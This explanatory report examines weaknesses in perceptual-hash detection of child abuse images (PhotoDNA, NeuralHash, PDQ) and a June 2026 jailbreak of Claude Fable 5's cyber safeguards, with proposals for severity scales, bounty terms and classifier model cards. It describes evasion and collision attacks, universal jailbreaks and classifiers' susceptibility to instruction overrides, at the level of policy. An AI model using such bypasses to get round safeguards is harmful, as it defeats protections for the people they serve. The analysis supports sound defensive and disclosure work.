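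Publishing details of the test behind the 1 in 50 billion figure would have avoided much of this confusion. The number and type of test pictures and the definition of an error would help an offender very little, but they would have let the European Commission check whether the figure measured what mattered for its policy. Secrecy about the algorithm seems to have extended to test details that didn't need to be secret.

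### Disclosure and repair

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel reported their findings before publication to Microsoft and to Apple, whose matcher, NeuralHash, was also in the study. Apple reproduced every result, acknowledged the problems and said it was investigating solutions. The researchers describe their discussions with Microsoft as constructive and confirm that their results hold for the version of PhotoDNA in use. CyberInsider, a security news site, reports that the researchers also coordinated the March 2026 analysis with Microsoft. The company confirmed that at least some of the attacks work on the deployed version, but the details remained private for safety reasons.

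The two papers disclosed different amounts. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel published error rates and example pairs, and offered their own scripts only to legitimate researchers on request. An offender gains little from knowing that two celebrities' portraits happen to match. The mathematical description in the later paper is much more useful to an attacker. Other researchers can also check it and improve on it, which the leaked software did not allow. None of the studies reports that offenders have used these weaknesses, though successful evasion would rarely leave a record.

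Microsoft can fix some of PhotoDNA's problems. Steinebach cites a June 2023 notice of an update that handled certain edits better, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel write that the company keeps working to reduce false positives. Replacing the hash function would be harder, because the organisations that hold the original abuse images would have to hash them all again and every company would need the new list. Companies that hold only the old hashes can't convert them to new ones.

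A secret key like the one Google added to Gmail's file classifier would also be awkward here. If every company had its own key, the same abuse image would have a different hash at each one. Child protection organisations would have to compute a separate list for each company, and companies could no longer simply exchange hashes. PhotoDNA is useful largely because so many organisations share one function, but this also makes the function hard to replace once it is no longer secret.

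### NeuralHash and PDQ

Apple was more open about NeuralHash. In August 2021 it announced that iPhones would use this perceptual hash to check photographs being uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service, and it published technical documents about the system. Apple could view the matching pictures only after an account had about 30 of them, and a person would then review them. Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one in a trillion per year.

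Apple's figure came with a calculation, unlike the one for PhotoDNA. Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* explains that Apple measured about 3 false matches in 100 million pictures, then assumed a much worse rate of 1 in a million to be safe. Apple also assumed a photo library larger than any user's, and set the number of matches needed to flag an account so that the risk of wrongly flagging it would be below one in a trillion. At the assumed rate, a library of 5 million photographs would be expected to produce five false matches, and 30 would be extremely unlikely.

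Because Apple showed its reasoning, outsiders can find its weak point, which is that the calculation depends on false matches being independent. Many people have hundreds of photographs of the same child in the same room, and if one falsely matches, others might too. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found 12 pairs of different celebrity portraits with identical NeuralHash hashes, but no such pairs among pictures without people. This suggests what to test, though it doesn't prove that Apple's estimate was wrong, especially as the system required so many matches. Nobody can examine the figure for PhotoDNA in the same way.

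NeuralHash also shows how little secrecy is possible on phones. Researchers extracted the software and, soon after its release, showed that they could make harmless pictures match chosen hashes. Apple withdrew the plan after strong criticism over privacy and security, but the software remained on its devices. Around the end of 2023, Apple installed a new version on Macs without explanation. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel write that nobody has yet figured out how this version works internally, but they could still run it. It made about as many false matches on unaltered portraits as the old version.

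NeuralHash offers some evidence for early openness. Critics found weaknesses before Apple had flagged any users, whereas governments and more than 150 organisations had relied on PhotoDNA for years before comparable studies appeared. But critics also objected to NeuralHash as surveillance, so Apple might have withdrawn even a technically perfect matcher. Apple's openness was also partly forced, because it had to put the software on every customer's phone.

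PDQ is a perceptual hash for images that Facebook (now Meta) open-sourced in 2019. Anyone can read the code, test it and run it without a licence. PDQ is still vulnerable despite being public. Steinebach cites attacks that created matching pairs of different images for both PDQ and PhotoDNA. In *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, Jain, Cretu and de Montjoye (2022) tested perceptual hashing for client-side scanning and could alter more than 99.9% of images to avoid detection while preserving their content.

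Capable researchers defeated PhotoDNA, NeuralHash and PDQ, even though the systems' owners had disclosed very different amounts. This suggests a difficulty with perceptual hashing itself. A hash must match slightly altered copies of a picture without matching different pictures, and an attacker can look for cases where these two aims conflict. Openness may help researchers find these cases sooner, but three systems are too few to tell how much sooner, particularly as researchers are likely to choose whichever matcher is easiest to obtain or most prominent.

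### Which failures can other safeguards catch?

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images, defended detection technology in June 2026. *Separating fact from fiction on the technology used to detect child sexual abuse*, by its chief technology officer (Sexton, 2026), compares a detection system to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice covers the holes in the one before it. Besides hash matching, Sexton lists moderation, human review, signs of grooming in users' behaviour, and tools that detect new abuse images. Sexton also wants companies to be open about how their systems operate and to give people a way to challenge false positives.

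Sexton doesn't mention the PhotoDNA studies and, in one passage, overlooks the problem they raise. Sexton explains hashing there with examples such as SHA-256, a cryptographic hash for which two different files practically never match by accident, and concludes that a match shows the content is abuse. With a perceptual hash, a match is strong evidence, but different pictures can also match, so the human review that Sexton recommends is necessary.

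Human review handles false matches on a server well. A moderator who opens a flagged file and finds a celebrity's portrait can dismiss it in seconds, whether the match was accidental or created by an attacker. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *EU academic letter response* argues that critics made the same objection when companies adopted PhotoDNA and that "the false positive apocalypse has never materialized". That is reasonable evidence that the whole system, including reviewers, has prevented mass false accusations, but weaker evidence about the matcher's error rate, because false matches that reviewers dismiss never become public.

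Even when review works, a stranger looks at somebody's private photograph, and the owner may lose access to the account while waiting for a decision. A large company could probably review 20,000 false matches a day, but 1.6 million would make it hard to find the real abuse. An attacker could also create false matches in bulk to waste reviewers' time.

Reviewers who see only the picture can't tell who uploaded it. In 2024, prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia declined to open about 2,300 investigations because the people concerned had done nothing wrong. Internet Policy Review's *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* reports that criminals had hijacked their social media accounts to post abuse material. Automated detection correctly flagged the material, but a prosecutor had to read each case before dropping it. The company might have helped these people by checking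 for signs of a stolen account before it sent its report, but a more accurate hash would not have helped them.

Missed images are harder to correct, because nobody reviews a file that the matcher hasn't flagged. Farid suggests combining several hashes with different weaknesses. An AI classifier that judges what a picture shows might help more, since an altered copy still looks like abuse. The studies give no combined miss rate for PhotoDNA and such a classifier, but attackers would have to defeat both with the same picture. That should be harder without access to the classifier, so it is reasonable to keep at least the classifier on a server.

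PhotoDNA is less likely to miss a collector by accident than to miss any one of their images. Farid told Fairbrother that offenders tend to have hundreds or thousands of images, and that a single match can lead to a search warrant for the rest. If PhotoDNA had an independent 24% chance of missing each known image, it would miss all five images in a set of five less than 0.1% of the time. This reasoning doesn't apply to someone who uses a reliable bypass on every file. Even when a collector is caught, a missed image may keep circulating and harming the child in it.

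End-to-end encryption removes much of the protection that review provides, because the company can't look at a flagged picture unless the system reveals it. This is central to the dispute over proposed European rules on detecting abuse material. In *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026), 594 researchers from 34 countries cited the work on PhotoDNA and urged the European Union to reject indiscriminate scanning of private messages. Preneel is among the letter's press contacts. The PhotoDNA findings support the letter's case against scanning on phones better than they support abandoning PhotoDNA on servers, where an offender takes a risk with every test and a moderator can check every match.

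None of the safeguards on Sexton's list addresses the information that hashes leak. Microsoft's FAQ describes PhotoDNA hashes as secure and impossible to reverse engineer, and child protection organisations share them on that understanding. The rough shapes that Deryck and colleagues recovered are far from the original photographs, but a list of hashes is more sensitive than its holders assumed. Reviewers and additional classifiers can't change that, so the remedy is to restrict who receives the hashes, which need to stay secret even if Microsoft publishes the algorithm.

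## Case report: the Claude Fable 5 jailbreak

Three days after Claude Fable 5 was released, the US government, worried about a reported bypass, issued an order that took the model offline worldwide. The evidence was in an unpublished report by Amazon's researchers. By contrast, researchers needed years to show how PhotoDNA could fail, and companies kept using it afterwards.

### Release, suspension and return

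On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying AI model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic considered Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts. Fable 5's safeguards were meant to prevent general users from using those abilities.

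Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards, and the government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a directive imposing export controls, which are rules on who may receive a sensitive technology. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using either model, even inside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls this the first use of export control powers to restrict an AI model.

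On June 26 the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 came back on July 1 with a new classifier. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

### Was the bypass serious?

Anthropic disputed the government's view from the first evening. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic said it had seen a demonstration in which Fable 5 identified a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. It argued that recalling models over such findings would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

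Anthropic's June 30 account added that, in one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tested other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code.

The government treated the bypass as a national security risk, and officials called the source a "highly credible trusted partner". CNAS gives an account less favourable to Anthropic, in which researchers at Amazon and several other companies had bypassed the safeguards, and the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable the model. Anthropic believed the government had received one potential jailbreak. The two accounts differ on how much evidence there was and whether the company had a fair chance to respond.

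The comparison with weaker models is good evidence of what the bypass produced, but weaker evidence of what it could have produced. If a tester uses a bypass on easy problems, weaker models will solve them too, and the result doesn't show whether the bypass would have worked on a hard problem that only Fable 5 could solve. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos 5 and gave access only to routine defensive work. The announcement describes no attempt to use the technique on harder flaws, which would be the most useful test.

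This gap makes a short precautionary pause easier to defend than a suspension of almost three weeks. On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better case about severity, since the government never published anything to contradict the test results. The end of the controls doesn't show how severe the bypass was, because the government lifted them after Anthropic had added a safeguard and might have done so whether the original bypass was dangerous or trivial.

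### Judging an unpublished report

A few outsiders saw some of the evidence. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty programme, read the report and called the government's response disproportionate. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* mentions a podcast in which she discussed reviewing parts of it. Everyone else had to decide which of Anthropic, the government and Moussouris to trust. Two weeks into the suspension, CNAS wrote that the jailbreak's severity "remains contested".

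There was a good reason to keep the technique itself secret, because no repair was ready. That reason doesn't cover the results. Outsiders could have judged the dispute much better if they had known:

- how hard the flaws were to find;
- how many attempts the researchers had made;
- whether the exploit code worked;
- how other models did on the same tasks.

None of this would help someone repeat the bypass. GAO later published a similar summary of its covert tests, giving outcomes but no techniques. Anthropic released some of the same information about Fable 5 on June 30, but by then the suspension was ending, and Anthropic had the most to gain from a low estimate.

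The secrecy also made a quick repair harder. Coordinated disclosure begins with telling the owner about the flaw, but the directive gave no details, so Anthropic first had to identify the report that it believed had prompted the order.

CNAS proposes that two US bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency, run a standing process for handling new jailbreaks. They would receive each jailbreak, reproduce it and its variants, test it on other companies' models, assess its severity and authorise public disclosure in a way that limits the risk. These tests would address the two main uncertainties about the Amazon report, which were how far the bypass reached and whether it gave users anything they couldn't get from other models. The weak point is that the government would also decide what the public learns about evidence it might use to restrict a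 model.

Anthropic supports giving the government a legal power to block unsafe releases, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It has also promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and to share new safeguards with them for independent testing. These promises widen the vetted group that sees the details, but researchers and customers outside it would still depend on what the group chose to publish.

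### The repair and its cost

Anthropic trained the new classifier to recognise the behaviour in the Amazon report, and says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. When a request triggers the classifier, the user receives a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead.

Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same flaws. If Anthropic is right about the severity, the repair mostly moved a low-risk task from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 and removed very little danger. If the bypass could have reached Fable 5's stronger abilities, the repair was more valuable, because Opus 4.8 doesn't have them.

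The 99% figure applies to the specific technique in the report, and Anthropic gave no figure for variants. Resilient Cyber writes that CAISI independently verified the 99%. Anthropic's announcement says, more loosely, that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought the old safeguards were that strong too, this supports Anthropic's view of the original risk more than the need for a repair.

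The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't say how many more, and the number matters. If a programmer's coding tool sends 200 requests a day, wrongly flagging an extra one in 10,000 would interrupt the programmer about once every 50 days, while an extra one in 100 would do so about twice a day.

Security specialists had already complained about false positives. While researching the post about jailbreak scores, Resilient Cyber's author asked Fable 5 for recent literature on jailbreaks, triggered a classifier and was switched to Opus 4.8. This is only one case, but it is awkward because defenders need to read about attacks. Anthropic later reduced false positives in biology by rewriting the classifier's rules, so those caused by a hurried repair need not be permanent.

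### How the safety margin limits a bypass

Anthropic's argument that the Amazon bypass was minor depends on the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that Fable 5's classifiers block on purpose. The table uses invented scores to show how a margin works. The classifier blocks anything at or above its threshold, and a bypass disguises a request so that its score falls by 0.25.

| Request | Normal score | Score with the bypass | Threshold of 0.7 (small margin) | Threshold of 0.3 (large margin) |
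|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a working cyberattack | 0.90 | 0.65 | The bypass succeeds | Blocked even with the bypass |
| Find a simple flaw that other tools can find | 0.50 | 0.25 | Allowed without a bypass | The bypass succeeds |
| Debug ordinary code | 0.35 | Not needed | Allowed | Wrongly blocked |

The bypass yields a cyberattack when the margin is small. When the margin is large, the same bypass yields only the simple flaw, which is roughly what Anthropic says happened with Fable 5. The larger margin leaves the programmer in the last row worse off.

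A large margin makes the model refuse many harmless tasks, and anyone who gets it to do one of them can truthfully report a jailbreak. A more cautious classifier may therefore lead to more reports of successful bypasses even though fewer dangerous requests get through. If the owner responds to each report by blocking more, the margin grows each time and honest users can do a little less with the model.

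A margin only protects against disguises that change the score by a moderate amount. No margin that customers would tolerate could stop a bypass that lowered the first request's score from 0.90 to 0.10. CNAS writes that, according to Fable 5's safety documentation, the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer autonomous tasks within days. Anthropic said at the end of June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, but it expects someone eventually will.

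Anthropic therefore combines the margin with monitoring meant to detect successful attacks and shut them down. To make this possible, it requires customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days, a policy it acknowledges "carries real costs for us with customers".

### Four categories of cyber use

Outsiders can't tell whether a bypass reached the margin or something worse unless they know what the owner meant to block. In early July, Anthropic published a detailed list, in four categories, of the cyber tasks that Fable 5's classifiers should allow or block.

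| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's defences by breaking in, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
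| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing existing malware | Allow, though the margin causes some false positives |

The first two categories differ mainly in who benefits. Anthropic prohibits tasks that help attackers far more than defenders, are overtly criminal or could do very great harm. High-risk tasks are part of a security professional's daily work, and their legitimacy depends on who does them and with whose permission. A classifier that reads only the request can't reliably detect either. Verified access would give Anthropic the stronger proxy that Cofone and Strandburg recommend. Until it exists, honest professionals can't use these functions.

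The line between the second and third categories depends on what other companies' models can do. If only Fable 5 can find a certain kind of flaw, searching for it is high-risk. Once several widely available models can find it, the same search becomes low-risk, and Anthropic thinks defenders should then be able to use Fable 5 for it too. This policy follows the security consensus, which Anthropic endorses in the same document, that responsibly publishing a software flaw helps the people who repair software more than those who attack it.

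Publishing the list probably helps attackers very little, since they already expected Fable 5 to refuse to write ransomware. It helps customers more, because a security firm can see in advance that Fable 5 won't help break into a client's network, and a programmer whose debugging request is refused can tell that the refusal was a mistake rather than a policy.

The list describes what Anthropic wants the classifiers to do, not how well they do it. For low-risk requests, "many" allowed and "a large fraction" blocked could mean that 30% are blocked or that 60% are. Anthropic didn't publish the size of the safety margin or the share of harmful requests that get through in each category. Customers can estimate some of the false positives by sending harmless requests, but outsiders can't easily measure the misses without breaking the rules. Since a breakdown by category would also help attackers,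 Anthropic could give it only to approved testers and publish an overall rate.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The same document contains an early draft of a scale for grading jailbreaks, which Anthropic was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Scorers give each jailbreak points on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
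| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Public tools or weaker models can do the same | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many tasks or targets the technique works on | A single software flaw | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
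| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Already public, or nearly as easy to find |

Capability gain concerns skill in cyberattacks, and ease of weaponisation concerns skill in using AI models. A jailbreak can score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation if it helps even an expert hacker but is very hard to operate.

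The sum of the four scores determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level should be several times more serious than the one below. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) includes two of the examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. An example of a well-known database attack, taken from common tutorials, is rated CJS-0.

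Scorers can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it because one output is dangerous enough by itself, because a fix isn't likely soon, or because the jailbreak is worse when combined with others. This rule stops a company from lowering an embarrassing level after calculating it, but the company can still choose low scores for the individual axes.

A scorer's judgement matters most on the first axis, capability gain, because a zero there makes the rating CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. On Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, weaker models could do everything that Fable 5 did, so the jailbreak would presumably score zero. Someone who believed that the bypass could reach harder flaws would score it higher. The scale therefore helps locate the disagreement, but resolving it would require the tests that the public never saw.

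Capability gain also changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else could would have been serious. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same output adds nothing and the level is CJS-0. This is a sensible way to measure what one jailbreak adds, but it is less suited to measuring total danger, since scores can fall simply because dangerous abilities have become widely available.

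Anthropic modelled the scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber calls the four axes a solid start but warns against repeating the mistakes people made with CVSS. For years, US agencies set repair deadlines mainly by CVSS score, which didn't reflect whether anyone was exploiting the flaw or whether the affected system was exposed. The government has since replaced that approach. A jailbreak score has a similar gap, because the same technique does much more damage in a model that controls a company's servers than in one that answers customers' questions.

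CNAS's proposed severity test covers part of this gap. Like Anthropic's draft, it has four axes, but one of them is whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long autonomous task. Anthropic's draft has no separate axis for this, though it matters more as people give models longer tasks.

Resilient Cyber also objects to developers owning the scale that grades their own products, and prefers that an independent body, such as the software security organisation OWASP, maintain it. The author helped found OWASP's competing scoring project and so isn't neutral, but the objection is good, because a company that wants to keep a model on sale has a reason to find that weaker models can do the same things.

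### Should credit for secrecy expire?

Secrecy lowers a jailbreak's score on the discoverability axis. A technique can score zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and the same technique gets the full score if it becomes public. This is reasonable for deciding what to repair first, because a team that receives two equally powerful jailbreaks should start with the one that people are already sharing.

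The credit is also limited, because the scores are added. A zero for discoverability lowers the total but can't cancel a high capability gain, so an owner can't call a powerful jailbreak harmless just because few people know about it. A zero for capability gain does end the scoring.

Anthropic gives a zero to a technique that requires months of specialist work "and/or" that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. Mitchell summarises the same step as specialist work *and* confidential reporting, which would be a much stricter test. With "or", a technique that one researcher found in an afternoon and kept quiet scores the same as one that took a team six months, even though the researcher's silence doesn't stop someone else from finding it just as quickly.

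This gets worse over time. If there is a 5% chance each month that someone else finds a confidential technique, the chance that nobody else has found it is about 86% after three months but only 54% after a year. For an easier technique with a 20% monthly chance, the figures are 51% and 7%. A zero that was fair on the day of the report could be badly wrong a year later, even if the original reporter never tells anyone.

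Recent testing suggests that the higher rate may often be closer to the truth. CNAS notes that the AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. When there are that many, a reporter who keeps one secret adds little protection, because an attacker can find and use any of the others.

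The credit could also slow repairs. Anthropic plans to match its response to a jailbreak's severity, so a lower severity level for a confidential report would probably mean less urgency. This would bring back the situation Schneier described, in which companies neglected flaws that researchers had reported privately. A researcher who wanted a faster repair could then raise the level by publishing, which the company and the public should want to avoid.

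It would be better if the credit for confidentiality expired. Scorers could rate how hard the technique is to find, then lower that score for confidentiality only for a fixed period, such as 90 days. After that, they would score it as if the reporter's silence gave no protection. The draft allows scorers to raise the level when no repair is expected soon, but it doesn't require them to, and it sets no date for reassessment.

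Even after the credit ended, the reporter could keep the technique secret for as long as the prompt remained dangerous, while the owner followed Shannon's advice and planned as if attackers already had it. The main drawback is that an owner with many old, unrepaired jailbreaks would see their levels rise together and find it harder to decide which to fix first, though the rise would accurately show that the owner had fallen behind.

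### Reporting a cyber jailbreak

Anthropic opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a website where companies receive reports of security flaws. Its terms are much more open than those of Anthropic's weapons-related bounty. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers may publish their findings after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other affected developers.

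By Park and Park's reasoning, this makes looking for jailbreaks less of a burden for well-meaning people, who no longer have to accept permanent silence. How much it helps depends on how long Anthropic can delay agreeing to publication. The programme also pays nothing, although Anthropic has warned that without well-paid channels a malicious researcher may have a reason to sell a jailbreak on the black market. Researchers can be paid for a weapons jailbreak and stay silent, or report a cyber jailbreak unpaid and eventually discuss it. Nothing obvious prevents a company from offering both payment and eventual publication.

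Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference between the two programmes better than the severity of the risks does. After the suspension, Anthropic urgently needed to show it could handle reports about cyberattacks, whereas no comparable crisis had occurred over biological or chemical weapons. The timing fits, but Anthropic may also have seen cyber jailbreaks as safer to discuss, since security researchers already have customs for publishing software flaws.

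Anthropic has set up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, it has promised to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It announced no repair deadlines for less severe ones, so an outside researcher with a medium-level finding can report it and may discuss it later, but does not know when to expect a repair.

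In late November 2026, Anthropic's page still described the severity scale as an early draft. By then the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, had proposed its own rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system resembles CVSS and grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria correspond closely to three of the axes in Anthropic's draft. A common system would make it harder for one company to choose a scale that makes its own models look good. But the forum's members build the models that the system would grade, so Resilient Cyber's objection about ownership also applies to it.

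## Published limitations and the duty to publish them

A severity scale grades a jailbreak after someone has found it, but a company choosing a classifier needs to know beforehand how often it fails and on what kinds of content. Developers usually publish this in a model card, a short document on an AI model's purpose, performance and limitations. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the format in 2019. A system card covers a whole product, including the safeguards around the model. For example, OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes separate classifiers for the user's written request and any pictures the user supplies, and a final check on the generated image. Publishing where the checks are gives attackers little help, but customers also need to know how often each check fails.

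### Two classifiers from one company

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) covers gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of text classifiers that anyone can download. The model reads a policy written by the customer and decides whether a piece of content breaks it. OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that looks for child abuse images that aren't yet in any database. ROOST, a non-profit that builds free safety tools, calls it the first model card for a classifier of this kind in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026).

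| | gpt-oss-safeguard | Child abuse image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Test material | An internal set, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set, and ToxicChat, a public set of questions to a chatbot | Images from past cases, real uploads, and trials by partner companies |
| Error rates | Combined scores, with no separate rates for misses and false alarms | Detection rates, and the trade-off between misses and false alarms |
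| Languages or groups | 14 languages, but only for answering exam questions | Results by estimated age, race and sex |
| Stated weaknesses | Dedicated classifiers can be more accurate; slow and expensive to run on everything | Weaker on the youngest children and some racial groups; not tested on video |

The combined scores for gpt-oss-safeguard are hard to use because most are F1 scores, which merge the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful content caught. The larger model scored 82.9% on the 2022 set and 79.3% on ToxicChat. A classifier that wrongly flags a lot of harmless content can get the same F1 score as one that misses a lot of harmful content.

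| Classifier | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged | Share of flags that are correct | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to flag | 265 | 39 | 95% | 82.9% |
| Quick to flag | 50 | 343 | 73% | 82.9% |

A clinic worried about poisoners would want a classifier that misses few dangerous messages, while a forum that automatically deletes flagged posts might prefer one that flags few harmless posts. Neither could tell from the published score which kind it was getting.

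The larger model scored only 46.3% on OpenAI's internal test, which gave it several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right under every one. A model can therefore score low even if it is usually right on each policy. If the judgements were independent, 46.3% could mean the model was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, or 96% on each of twenty. OpenAI didn't state the number of policies. The score is still useful for comparison, since OpenAI's private classifier got 52.2% on the same test and the much larger GPT-5 got 43.2%.

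OpenAI points out that the language results come from a chat setting and don't directly assess classification. At its highest reasoning setting, the larger model answered 85% of the exam questions correctly in Spanish and 60% in Yoruba. The lower Yoruba score is a good reason to suspect that the model also classifies Yoruba badly, but a Nigerian platform would have to run its own test to find out.

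OpenAI also tested whether a user's message could override the models' standing instructions. In one test, the smaller model resisted 51% of attempts, compared with 64% for the general-purpose model it came from. OpenAI considers these results less important because users aren't supposed to chat with a classifier. But a classifier processes whatever an attacker writes, so a tendency to follow instructions in the text it is classifying could matter a great deal. The report includes no test of whether this happens during classification.

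The model card for the image classifier gives customers more to act on. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main signal detected 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, and between 84.5% and 90.3% for the other racial groups. It missed nearly 39% of the first group, two and a half to four times the share it missed in the others. OpenAI could have published only a respectable overall rate, which would have hidden this gap.

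Publishing the gap carries limited risk by Cofone and Strandburg's test, because an offender can't change who appears in an existing picture and would still face a 61% chance of detection. A platform can use the information immediately. François, Mitchell and colleagues argue in *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (2026) that a team that knows its classifier's weak spots can add other safeguards or send more of that material to human reviewers. They answer the worry about helping offenders by citing the security consensus on obscurity and defence in depth. This supports publishing detection rates by group, but it wouldn't justify describing the missed images' common features in enough detail for offenders to imitate them.

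Fear of criticism and lawsuits discourages companies from publishing their classifiers' limitations. The first company to publish may also look like the worst, because there is nobody to compare it with. Rodriguez and colleagues note that other developers of these classifiers publish no model cards, so nobody can tell whether those developers' classifiers treat Black children any better.

Even candidly published figures can be hard to compare, because they may measure different things. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) lists results from three early partners. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit found that the classifier caught 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. The 72% measures how often a flag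 was right, while the 90% measures the share of harmful material the classifier caught. The ban rate also depends on invideo's rules about whom to ban. OpenAI gives a clearer comparison with its existing tool, estimating that on user uploads the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images while finding about as much abuse. If the old tool found 100 abusive images among 1,000 flags, the new one would find roughly 100 among 520, so reviewers would have about half as many images to check.

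### Open weights or vetted access

OpenAI released these two classifiers on very different terms. It published the weights of gpt-oss-safeguard as a preview, saying it wanted feedback from the research and safety community. With the weights, both researchers and attackers can test the classifier in private.

Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's new safety tools*, reported the resulting criticism for Fortune. David Krueger, an AI safety professor at the research institute Mila, said the release would make it easier to develop ways around "the classifiers and other similar safeguards". The risk to other safeguards is the more worrying, since different models share so many errors. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute expected some short-term problems but stronger defences in the long run. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, thought determined attackers would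 succeed anyway. His group had accidentally found a method that got past all the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time. He still considered open classifiers useful against less determined people.

Trager's argument is strongest for a small company that would otherwise have no filter, and weaker for one that could train its own. OpenAI's report acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, so a company that trained one would get better accuracy as well as a model that attackers can't download.

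OpenAI also defends its own systems with a different classifier from the one it published. This internal classifier, Safety Reasoner, examines content selected by smaller, faster classifiers. An attack developed on the public model might fail against these defences, although the study of Gmail's file classifier suggests that retraining alone wouldn't stop a well-equipped attacker. For a customer who runs gpt-oss-safeguard unchanged, only the written policy is private. Nobody has published a test of how much protection keeping it private gives, and it would be unwise to count on much.

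OpenAI gives only vetted organisations access to the child abuse classifier. They use it free through OpenAI's servers and never receive the weights. ROOST says applicants need a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST's free tool, Coop, provides both, so a small company without a safety team can qualify.

Vetting who gets access suits this classifier well. Open weights would bring less scrutiny than usual, since few researchers can lawfully hold abuse images to test it with, and an offender could test images on a private copy without risking a police report. However, vetting leaves the public relying largely on OpenAI's own figures.

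François and colleagues propose a way to test classifiers independently. A trusted body such as NCMEC would keep a set of verified images on a closed server, where developers could submit their classifiers without seeing the images. The server would return standardised results by type of content and demographic group. The test set would have to stay secret, or developers could tune their classifiers to it, but its owner could replace it if it leaked, unlike a classifier's design. OpenAI's model card also calls for shared, independent tests, and ROOST has begun a research project on the accuracy of such tools.

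### What the law requires

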